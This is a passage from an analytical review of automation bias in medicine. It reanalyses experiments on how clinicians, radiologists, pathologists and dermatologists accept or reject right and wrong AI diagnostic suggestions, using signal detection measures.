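If participants differ in how readily they accept recommendations, pooling their responses can make discrimination look worse than it is for any of them. Suppose that half of the participants accept 98% of right recommendations and 79% of wrong ones, while the other half accept 69% and 21%. Each half has a d′ of about 1.3, but together they accept 83.5% and 50%, which gives the pooled d′ of 0.98. The real participants may therefore have been somewhat better judges than the pooled figure implies. Calculating d′ for each person would test this, although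 10 right and 11 wrong recommendations would give only rough estimates.

The pooled rates also combine easily spotted errors with subtle ones, and early decisions with those made after many rounds of feedback. Twenty-eight of the 68 participants accepted the first wrong recommendation, which came after four correct ones in a row.

### Lower trust in advice they still accepted

Choudhury and colleagues estimated that wrong recommendations received trust scores 0.77 points lower than correct ones on the seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04). Their statistical model accounted for differences in trust between participants and between vignettes, and adjusted for perceived difficulty and position in the series. Participants gave these ratings before receiving feedback on the case, so something in the vignette or the recommendation must have made the wrong advice less convincing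 on average.

Choudhury and colleagues therefore warn that lower trust in incorrect advice does not necessarily mean that people will reject it. That is true, but the ratings and decisions are more consistent than the warning implies. For a nurse with up to ten years of experience judging an easier case halfway through series A, the model predicts a trust score of about 4.8 for a right recommendation and 4.0, the midpoint of the scale, for a wrong one. People who are undecided on average about a recommendation and accept it half the time aren't acting against their own judgement.

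Participants' attitudes and actions would truly conflict only if individuals accepted recommendations they had rated as untrustworthy. The averages cannot show how often this happened, and Choudhury and colleagues note that they did not establish whether participants recognized errors before accepting them. The most useful figure would be the acceptance rate among recommendations that a participant rated below 4.

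The trust scale also makes the distinction harder to study. It measures how likely someone is to act on advice, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude, and in Lee and See's sequence an intention comes just before the act. Participants also rated their trust after making their decision, so some may have adjusted their ratings to justify it. Both features should make trust scores match decisions more closely.

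### Difficulty, prior attitudes and the previous case

Participants trusted recommendations less on cases they found harder, by 0.47 points. This could be sensible caution, or a recommendation that doesn't fit the patient may make the case seem harder. An exploratory analysis suggests that the trust gap between right and wrong recommendations was 0.33 points smaller on harder cases. If so, participants were also worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones on those cases.

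In the same analysis, the gap was 0.70 points larger among participants with more than ten years of experience. The researchers treat both findings as hypotheses for later studies because the sample was small and they tested several such differences at once.

People rated beforehand, on a five-point scale, how much they would like to use AI in their practice. Each additional point went with a trust score 0.39 points higher. Their general trust in AI, measured at the same time, had no clear association with their scores after adjusting for the other factors. The link with intention was clear only in series B, so it may not hold in another set of cases.

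For each extra point of trust in the preceding recommendation, trust in the current one was also 0.27 points higher. A convincing recommendation may make people more trusting of the next one. But Choudhury and colleagues don't interpret the result as causal, because successive ratings from the same person tend to be similar anyway. Some people habitually use the upper end of a scale, and some have a stable opinion of AI. Memory of the system's recent performance could also produce this pattern. To separate these explanations, researchers could show the same vignette to some people after a right recommendation and to others after a wrong one, in random order.

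Over the whole session, trust fell by 0.056 points per case in series A, or about one point in total, but did not change in series B. The two series contained the same number of errors but differed in their cases, the order of the errors and the time limit, so it is impossible to tell which of these differences kept trust stable in series B.

### Physicians who could ignore the advice

The participants in that study had to judge every recommendation. At work, a doctor may skim an AI system's answer, read it closely or ignore it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested physicians under conditions closer to this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two equal groups and gave everyone six vignettes to diagnose in 75 minutes. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations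 alongside conventional resources. One group received the recommendations unaltered, while the other received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

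Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers. A participant listed three possible diagnoses with findings for and against each, named the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. The groups scored as follows:

| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
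| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages probably understate the effect of the errors on the cases that contained them. If the averages cover all six cases, and if both groups performed equally well on the three unaltered ones, the errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points and the top-diagnosis score by about 37 points on the three altered cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

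The size of the reasoning effect depends heavily on the scoring. The registry entry awards 18 points for the best top diagnosis and 9 for a reasonable one, but at most one point for each other correct item. If each listed diagnosis can earn one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, the top diagnosis makes up 18 of 30 points. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025) registered a plan before the trial began that would have awarded the top diagnosis at most 2 points. The errors clearly worsened the top diagnosis, so the main conclusion does not depend on the change in scoring. But under the original plan, the 14-point difference in reasoning might have been considerably smaller or larger, depending on how much the errors affected the rest of the answer.

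These physicians lost 14 points when given bad advice, even though they had been trained. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether the training reduced the loss.

The trial also had no group without AI, so calling the whole effect "automation bias" is slightly overconfident. The physicians who received errors saw three wrong recommendations in place of three correct ones. Suppose that on those three cases physicians would score 70% on their own, 85% with good advice and 57% with bad advice. The 28-point difference between good and bad advice would then combine 13 points of harm from following the errors with 15 points from losing the benefit of correct advice. A third group working without AI would make it possible to measure the two separately.

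### Rating every suggestion or consulting at will

Choudhury and colleagues know which recommendations their participants accepted, so d′ and c can be calculated, but they don't know what anyone would have diagnosed alone. Qazi and colleagues know what the physicians diagnosed, and they can attribute the difference between groups to the altered advice because it was assigned at random. However, a physician who gave the right diagnosis on an altered case may have spotted the error or never opened the recommendation, and the published scores don't show which happened.

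Asking for a judgement on every recommendation may also change how people judge. Choudhury and colleagues asked participants to assess the advice 21 times and told them after each case whether it had been right, which should make them more suspicious than a clinician who opens a chatbot between appointments. But their participants didn't have to work out a diagnosis themselves, and accepting a plausible one takes little effort. Many of the physicians in Pakistan were misled even though they had to write down evidence for and against three diagnoses, which gave them more opportunity to notice that something didn't fit.

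In both experiments, about half of the advice was wrong. Researchers include this many errors because they would otherwise need far more cases, but the high error rate makes the results hard to apply to a system that is usually right. People may check advice less carefully when errors are rare, which would be reasonable.

### Later studies with an unaided diagnosis

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) ran a trial comparing diagnosis with and without AI suggestions. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid talked to 260 simulated patients with conditions that are hard to diagnose. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, the physicians saw an AI system's suggested diagnoses as the conversation unfolded. In the other 120, the system still produced suggestions, but the physicians did not see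 them. The wrong suggestions were the system's own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers.

Physicians' first diagnosis matched the system's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when they could not. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (95% interval −3 to 37), so it might be due to chance. Without the consultations where the suggestion was hidden for comparison, all 29 matches would have looked like over-reliance. Physicians and language models often make the same mistakes, presumably because the same misleading symptoms lead both to the same wrong diagnosis.

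Choudhury and colleagues' participants accepted 374 wrong recommendations, but they might likewise have reached some of the same conclusions on their own. The share is probably smaller than in Madrid, because a planted error need not resemble one that people make on their own.

The system helped overall. Physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations when they could see its suggestions and 62% when they could not, after adjusting for physician and case. This result is less impressive because the researchers barred physicians from looking anything up, and one author works for the company that makes the system.

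In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 written questions. After answering each question, they saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

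Physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) where they were wrong and the model was right, and gave up their correct answer in 17 of the 48 (35%) where they were right and the model was wrong. These counts give a d′ of about 0.74 and a c of almost exactly zero, so in these disagreements the physicians favoured neither the model nor themselves. Their d′ is lower than that of Choudhury and colleagues' mostly nurse sample, but the comparison is unfair to the physicians because their d′ leaves out the cases where they and the model were both right, which are presumably the easiest to judge.

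The citations made a large difference:

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to the model's right answer | Gave up a right answer when the model was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0.34 | −0.56 |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 0.99 | +0.91 |

Physicians who saw support in the citations were much more likely to change their answer, whether or not the model was right. In signal detection terms, they had a much lower threshold for changing their answer and, if anything, poorer discrimination between right and wrong advice. However, the numbers for wrong answers are very small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians also judged the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those who already found that answer convincing may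 have been more inclined to see support for it.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (Columbia DBMI) describes an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady despite wrong advice with a convincing explanation, while lay people's accuracy fell by about 21%. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 28 physicians diagnose rare blood diseases before and after seeing ChatGPT's ten suggestions. Less experienced physicians improved, but specialists did not benefit significantly. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, physicians often failed to improve, and some did worse. Only the declines suggest over-reliance, because a list without the answer would not be expected to help.

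Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, then tested a remedy with 72 physicians trained in AI. This time both groups could open ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, which contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on three language models' ratings of their confidence in it. The light was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and green only if all three ratings showed complete confidence. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

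A light that changes from case to case can help people tell right advice from wrong, whereas a general accuracy figure mostly affects how readily they accept advice. Since the same group received both cues, the trial cannot show which one helped. The light may also work better on planted errors than on real ones. A language model can often detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted into its answer, but it may assign high confidence to its own mistakes, and other models may make the same ones.

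## Radiologists reading scans with wrong computer findings

Choudhury and colleagues found weak evidence that clinicians with more than ten years of experience were better at telling which recommendations were wrong. Medical images allow a firmer test of whether experience protects people from bad advice, because researchers can verify the correct answer and give the same images to trainees and to specialists with decades of practice. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious spot was cancer, and if the patient is still healthy two or three years later, the spot was almost certainly harmless.

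### A mammography experiment at three levels of experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from benign to probably cancer. The radiologists believed that a new AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the system was simulated. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct so that the system would seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

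| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. General suspicion can't explain this pattern, because it would have made the very experienced radiologists reject more of the right suggestions too, and they accepted as many of those as the novices did. The signal detection measure d′, which shows how well readers distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones, was at least 0 for the inexperienced group, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. These are lower bounds because a radiologist who gave a wrong rating did not necessarily choose the category that the system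 suggested.

The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high on the scale. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, while the other two groups scored 2.4 and 1.2. But even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

The experiment did not test the radiologists without AI. Suppose that on the 12 mammograms given wrong advice, the inexperienced radiologists would have got 50% right on their own and the very experienced ones 76%. The advice would then have lowered both groups' accuracy by about 30 percentage points, and the rise in accuracy with experience would reflect skill at reading mammograms rather than any difference in how much the advice swayed them.

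### Comparing readers with their own unaided readings

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, filled this gap on a small scale. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial software and once without. On ten of the scans, the software had marked a harmless structure, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm. These were the software's own mistakes. The table shows how often radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spot:

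| Radiologists (three per group) | Without AI | With the false mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without AI, the three groups dismissed these spots about equally often, so the gap in the right-hand column comes from how they responded to the marks. The inexperienced radiologists also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these spots instead of 9. These results are better evidence than Dratsch and colleagues' that experience protects radiologists from being swayed by the advice itself, although each group had only three people.

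The inexperienced radiologists had good reason to rely on the software, though. They found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with the software, while the very experienced radiologists found 94% on their own. Someone who misses almost a third of aneurysms should give the software's marks more weight than a specialist does, and will sometimes follow a false mark as a result.

In a 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's output. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points overall and 13.0 among students, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 among students. As Dratsch and colleagues also found, wrong feedback hurt students' accuracy more than it hurt accuracy overall, although students benefited about as much from correct feedback.

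Experience made less difference in a 2026 experiment by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. They made an AI system's errors plausible by shifting 30% of its BI-RADS categories by one step. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, when radiologists saw the wrong category before making their own decision, the least experienced followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. Each group had two radiologists, and the difference between the groups was seven readings out of 60. Radiologists would also have chosen the neighbouring category in some of these cases without any AI. In a separate set of cases, radiologists saw the AI's category only after a first reading, and in 33.9% of those cases they switched from a correct category to the AI's wrong one.

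Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope, show a similar tendency, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system that made large errors on about half of them. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), the experts averaged 0.51. Reliance fell by about 0.06 for each step up in experience, or 0.18 between those with under 5 years and those with over 15. However, the scale doesn't distinguish between moving towards a good estimate and moving towards a bad one. Experienced pathologists' lower reliance may therefore reflect acceptance bias, and is weak evidence that they caught more errors.

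Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts who had been right on their own moved to the wrong side of a clinically important threshold after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 judgements, or 7%. The 560 include all the judgements where the AI was right, so the risk from a wrong estimate was higher than 7%. Another 29 judgements changed from wrong to right. A ten-second countdown made the experts rely on the AI somewhat more, but the number of harmful changes was the same with and without it.

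In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists examined 115 throat biopsies with and without AI. Five times, a pathologist who had found an invasive cancer alone missed it when the AI missed it too. The less experienced pathologists followed the AI to a harmless or nearly harmless diagnosis, while the specialists chose severe precancer, a less dangerous mistake. The AI had displayed low confidence in all of these predictions, but the less experienced pathologists disregarded the warning. The claim about experience therefore rests on very few readings. Overall, the pathologists still found more cancers with the AI (88.8%) than without it (82.7%).

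### Two planted errors on chest X-rays

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decide each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw "Normal" or "Abnormal" on each image, and the experimenter read the result aloud. The researchers deliberately labelled 4 patients with lung cancer "Normal" and 8 without it "Abnormal". In one of these three sessions, the experimenter told the radiologists that the AI's results would be deleted, and in the other two that they would stay in the patient's record. One of the six radiologists realised the cover story was false, so the analysis covers five.

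| Session | Missed cancers that the AI called normal | Unneeded follow-ups of healthy patients whom the AI called abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with a box around the suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The AI's false alarms and missed cancers raised the radiologists' error rates by similar amounts. Without the first row, the false alarms would look far more misleading, because the radiologists would have sent about half of those healthy patients for a CT scan anyway but almost never missed the four cancers on their own. A real system would probably tend to miss subtler tumours, which people also find difficult.

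Keeping the AI's result on record increased unneeded follow-ups from 80.5% to 86.0%. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to only about two readings out of 40. The corresponding difference in missed cancers could be due to chance. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when any disagreement is on record. Similarly, two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said that in their own work they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. A radiologist who does this has already recognized the error, so getting better at spotting errors would not change the decision.

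Radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, although the AI drew boxes only on images it classified as abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues propose that the boxes saved effort, which left radiologists more attention for the other images. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time.

### Why a missing mark and a false mark mislead differently

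A false mark draws the radiologist's attention to a harmless spot. They may talk themselves into seeing a tumour there, but they can also examine the spot and recognize what it is. If the AI instead fails to mark a tumour, the radiologist has to search the whole image as thoroughly as they would without AI to find it, and they may stop early if they take the lack of a mark as reassurance.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms already marked by a first reader, either an AI system or another radiologist. Across both kinds of first reader, the radiologists found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%) and cleared 193 of the 394 false alarms (49%). They removed 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcium deposits, which are easy to recognize,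 but only 21% of those on benign masses. Their odds of correcting a mistake were about twice as high when the AI had made it as when a human colleague had.

The most direct evidence on cancers that software fails to mark comes from a British eye-tracking experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*. Ten breast screening readers, with a median of 14 years of experience, read 60 mammograms without software and then again six weeks later with a commercial program. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 healthy women whom it had falsely marked. With the software, the readers' median sensitivity for the missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%. They did better on the false marks, correctly clearing 39% of those healthy women with the software, compared with 21% without it.

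One example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why false marks might help readers. The software had marked three areas on a healthy woman's mammogram, with suspicion scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the software, but only two did with it. A low score may have reassured them about a spot that had worried them before. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists were told only "Abnormal", which gave them no such reassurance.

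Another possible explanation for both results is that the readers became more reluctant to recall anyone, since they recalled fewer healthy women as well as fewer women with cancer. The software may have caused this, but all the readers used it in the second round, so familiarity with the images or a change of habit could have contributed. A general reluctance would also have led them to miss more of the 26 cancers that the software marked correctly.

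Eye movements only partly explain why readers' sensitivity fell. On the cancers that the software missed, readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, attributes the loss of sensitivity to a visual search that "contracted", but a 6% drop in this rate is weak evidence for that. Readers may also have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

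Still, it is plausible that marks redirect the search. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes a different eye-tracking experiment, in which AI helped radiologists devote more of their attention to suspicious areas. This is useful if the marks cover every tumour, but harmful otherwise. Many of the radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study assumed that commercial software must be tuned to miss very little, and worried little about aneurysms it might have overlooked. The study tested only false marks, so although these did not mislead the very experienced radiologists, it does not show whether they would have noticed an aneurysm the software had failed to mark.

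### Errors at a realistic rate

Most of these experiments, like those with clinicians, used suggestions with unusually high error rates. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the main part of their experiment, and Pesapane and colleagues acknowledge that their 30% error rate is far above that of a system in clinical use.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a trial with a much lower rate of AI errors. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without an AI system, four weeks apart. The system made genuine errors in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). Pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% alone to 91.7% with the system.

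When the system was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of the 120 readings. This count overstates over-reliance, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, or 0.2% of all readings, the pathologist changed from right to wrong. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, since pathologists also went from right to wrong in 20 readings where they had not adopted an AI error.

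Real errors did little harm here because they were rare and mostly fell on cases that the pathologists also found hard. The small total does not mean that the pathologists were good at catching errors. They had been wrong when reading alone in at least 81 of the 120 readings, so they had a right answer to lose in at most 39, and they lost it in 12 of those. That rate of at least 31% is close to the third or so in Pesapane and colleagues' experiment and among the dermatology physicians whom Chanda and colleagues tested. The estimate is rough, because the 120 readings by eight people probably come from only 15 cases.

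Rejecting good advice was a much bigger problem in this trial. The pathologists gave a wrong diagnosis in about 437 assisted readings, but the system was wrong in only 120, so they must have rejected a correct diagnosis more than 300 times. If they had accepted every suggestion, they would have been right 97.7% of the time.

Outside experiments, researchers can observe agreement much more easily than correctness. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system who checked more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. Agreement wasn't clearly related to experience. This is consistent with the experiments, because a specialist who accepts more right findings and rejects more wrong ones than a novice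 can still have the same agreement rate.

The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that the radiologists may have learned from seeing which findings proved correct, or may have gradually come to defer to the system. Some radiologists still rejected half of the positive findings after years of use, while others accepted nearly all of them.

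## Dermatologists who rarely changed their diagnosis

A group of German dermatologists rarely changed their diagnosis after an AI suggestion, right or wrong, whereas most of the clinicians, radiologists and pathologists described so far were easily swayed by wrong suggestions. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years of experience. They took part online without pay, most of them after an email to members of their professional association.

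### Diagnosis, advice, final diagnosis

Each dermatologist judged 24 skin lesions from images, in three steps:

1. They set a slider between 0 (definitely benign) and 100 (definitely malignant).
2. A recommendation from a simulated AI system appeared on a second slider, without reasons.
3. They kept their answer or moved their slider.

The advice was right for 19 lesions and wrong for 5. It always appeared 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale, indicating fairly high confidence. The dermatologists knew that the system was right about 80% of the time, but they didn't learn which recommendations were wrong until the end. A slider position counted as correct at 61 or above for a malignant lesion and at 40 or below for a benign one. Anything from 41 to 60 counted as wrong.

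Because everyone gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice, the researchers could use two measures that Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

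The ideal is 100% on both. Cases where the person and the AI agree from the start don't count towards either measure.

| First diagnosis and advice | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Both right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 543 |

Relative AI reliance was 10.04% (139 of 1,384), and relative self-reliance was 85.6% (487 of 569). The dermatologists therefore corrected 139 diagnoses after good advice and abandoned 82 correct ones after bad advice. Including the few changes in the bottom two rows, they gained a net 54 correct diagnoses out of 5,352, which raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 64.9%. Accepting every suggestion would have raised it to 79.2%.

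That comparison somewhat favors the AI, because a dermatologist who set the slider at 50 to express doubt was automatically counted as wrong, while the AI's recommendations never fell in the middle of the scale.

### Resistance without discrimination

The dermatologists had a relative self-reliance of 85.6%, but they rejected good advice even more often than bad advice, so the high figure is not evidence that they could tell the two apart. They switched in 10.0% of the cases where switching would have helped and in 14.4% of the cases where it hurt. These rates give a d′ of −0.22 and a c of +1.17. The negative d′ means that, if anything, wrong advice moved them more than right advice did. The c is more than twice that of the cautious Reviewer C in the earlier example.

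The negative d′ is probably at least partly an artefact. Suppose a lesion is malignant, a dermatologist has set the slider at 30, and the AI recommends 80. The dermatologist has to move 62% of the way towards the advice before the answer counts as right. If the slider starts at 70 and the AI wrongly recommends 20, moving 20% of the way is enough for the answer to no longer count as right.

The five lesions with wrong advice also seem to have been harder. Before seeing any advice, the dermatologists were right 51% of the time on those lesions and 67% on the others. Küper and colleagues chose the five at random and acknowledge that difficulty may have affected the results. People are usually less sure of their answers on hard cases, so they are more willing to change them.

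Küper and colleagues conclude from the weight of advice that the dermatologists could distinguish right from wrong advice to some extent. This measure is how far a person moves towards the AI's position, as a share of the initial distance between the two. Someone who moves from 40 to 44 after the AI recommends 80 has a weight of 0.1, which was about the average here. The weight was slightly higher for right advice than for wrong advice. But the measure includes cases where the dermatologist and the AI already agreed, and they agreed more often when the AI was right. The dermatologists may therefore have moved more for right advice because it more often supported their own view.

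### Which dermatologists followed the advice

After the task, the dermatologists filled in questionnaires about their trust in the system and their attitudes to technology. Those who trusted the system more had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, meaning they tended to follow both good and bad advice more often. Küper and colleagues write that trust explained 24% of the variation in relative AI reliance, but the test statistic they report implies only about 6%. They appear to have reported the correlation, 0.24, without squaring it.

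Dermatologists who generally trust technology trusted and followed this system more. More experienced dermatologists trusted it less, followed good advice less often and resisted bad advice more often. Enjoying working with technology, feeling in control of it and enjoying demanding thinking had no clear effect. Dermatologists who were confident in their first diagnosis changed their answers less, but their confidence did not alter the link between trust and reliance. The researchers had planned to test most of these factors in a single model, but it fitted the data poorly, so they tested them one at a time.

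Experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy, before or after the advice. Without advice, dermatologists with more than five years of experience were right on 64.1% of the lesions, and those with less were right on 63.5%. The more experienced dermatologists were more inclined to reject advice, though their accuracy did not justify it.

Küper and colleagues compare the dermatologists with 250 members of the public who assigned artworks to periods in an earlier experiment by Küper and Krämer, *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*. The dermatologists trusted the AI less, followed good advice less often and rejected bad advice more often. In the art experiment, enjoying technology and feeling in control of it also predicted trust. The researchers suggest that people who know little about a subject rely on their attitude to technology, while experts rely on their own knowledge.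 This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks and stakes.

### Do experts distrust AI?

In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 24.6% were willing to trust AI to diagnose skin cancer and 39.4% were not. About 30% said they would accept an AI system only if its error rate matched that of the best dermatologist, a standard that a system introduced as 80% accurate would probably not meet. Experts in other fields may be similarly reluctant to rely on AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that novices relied too much on AI in tutoring decisions, while experts relied on it too little.

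Stated distrust does not reliably predict behaviour, though. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but relied on it just as much. Dermatologists' caution may also depend on what the AI suggests. A survey cited in *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* found that 76% of respondents would be more likely to take a biopsy if the AI called an apparently benign lesion malignant, while 73% would be no less likely to take one if it called a suspicious lesion benign. This difference is sensible, because missing a cancer is worse than taking an unnecessary biopsy. Küper and colleagues' counts do not separate the two kinds of disagreement, so we cannot tell whether the dermatologists were equally reluctant to change their diagnosis in both cases.

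The dermatologists may also have believed the AI's stated accuracy of 80% but overrated their own. If there are two possible answers and the dermatologist and the AI make independent errors, a dermatologist who is right 90% of the time should keep their own answer in a disagreement, because it has a 69% chance of being right. At the dermatologists' actual accuracy of 64%, the chance is only 31%. Nobody told them their score during the task, so they had little reason to revise a high opinion of themselves. *Annie, Are You Okay?* also cites evidence that people who overestimate their own performance rely too little on an accurate AI.

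### Does answering first commit people?

People may defend an answer once they have given it, and the dermatologists' first answer was still on the screen when the advice appeared. If this were the main reason they rarely changed their diagnosis, other people who answer before seeing advice should be almost as reluctant to switch.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this order in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In one part of the experiment, 86 lay people decided whether two photographs showed the same man, and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The table compares them with three other groups who also answered before seeing the AI's answer: Küper and colleagues' dermatologists; the lay people in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake; and the dermatology physicians whom Chanda and colleagues tested on written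 questions.

| Participants and task | Switched when the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists, skin images (Küper and colleagues) | 10% | 14% | −0.22 | +1.17 |
| Dermatology physicians, written questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 64% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Lay people, hotel reviews (Schemmer and colleagues) | 30% | 28% | 0.04 | +0.56 |
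| Lay people, pairs of faces (Kokje and colleagues) | 59% | 16% | 1.22 | +0.38 |

Answering first doesn't stop people from changing their minds. The physicians in Chanda et al. worked in the same specialty as the dermatologists in Küper et al. and switched to right answers about six times as often. The physicians could read passages that the model cited, whereas the dermatologists saw only a position on a slider, which gave them nothing to check. In the face experiment, people could look at the photographs again with the AI's answer in mind, and the AI was right 92.5% of the time.

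Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion could still make people somewhat less willing to switch. Measuring this effect requires an experiment that varies the order, as *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) did with 19 veterinary radiologists. They checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight saw it only after giving their own. Those eight changed their minds on 5% of the findings where they disagreed with the AI, an even lower rate than the dermatologists'.

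But the radiologists who saw the AI's output first agreed with it only slightly more often, on 91% of findings compared with 89% among those who answered first. If both groups would have disagreed with the AI equally often when working alone, seeing its output first removed only about a fifth of the disagreements. Committing to an answer first would then explain part of the resistance, but the radiologists would have kept most of their disagreements in either order.

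### What the order changes

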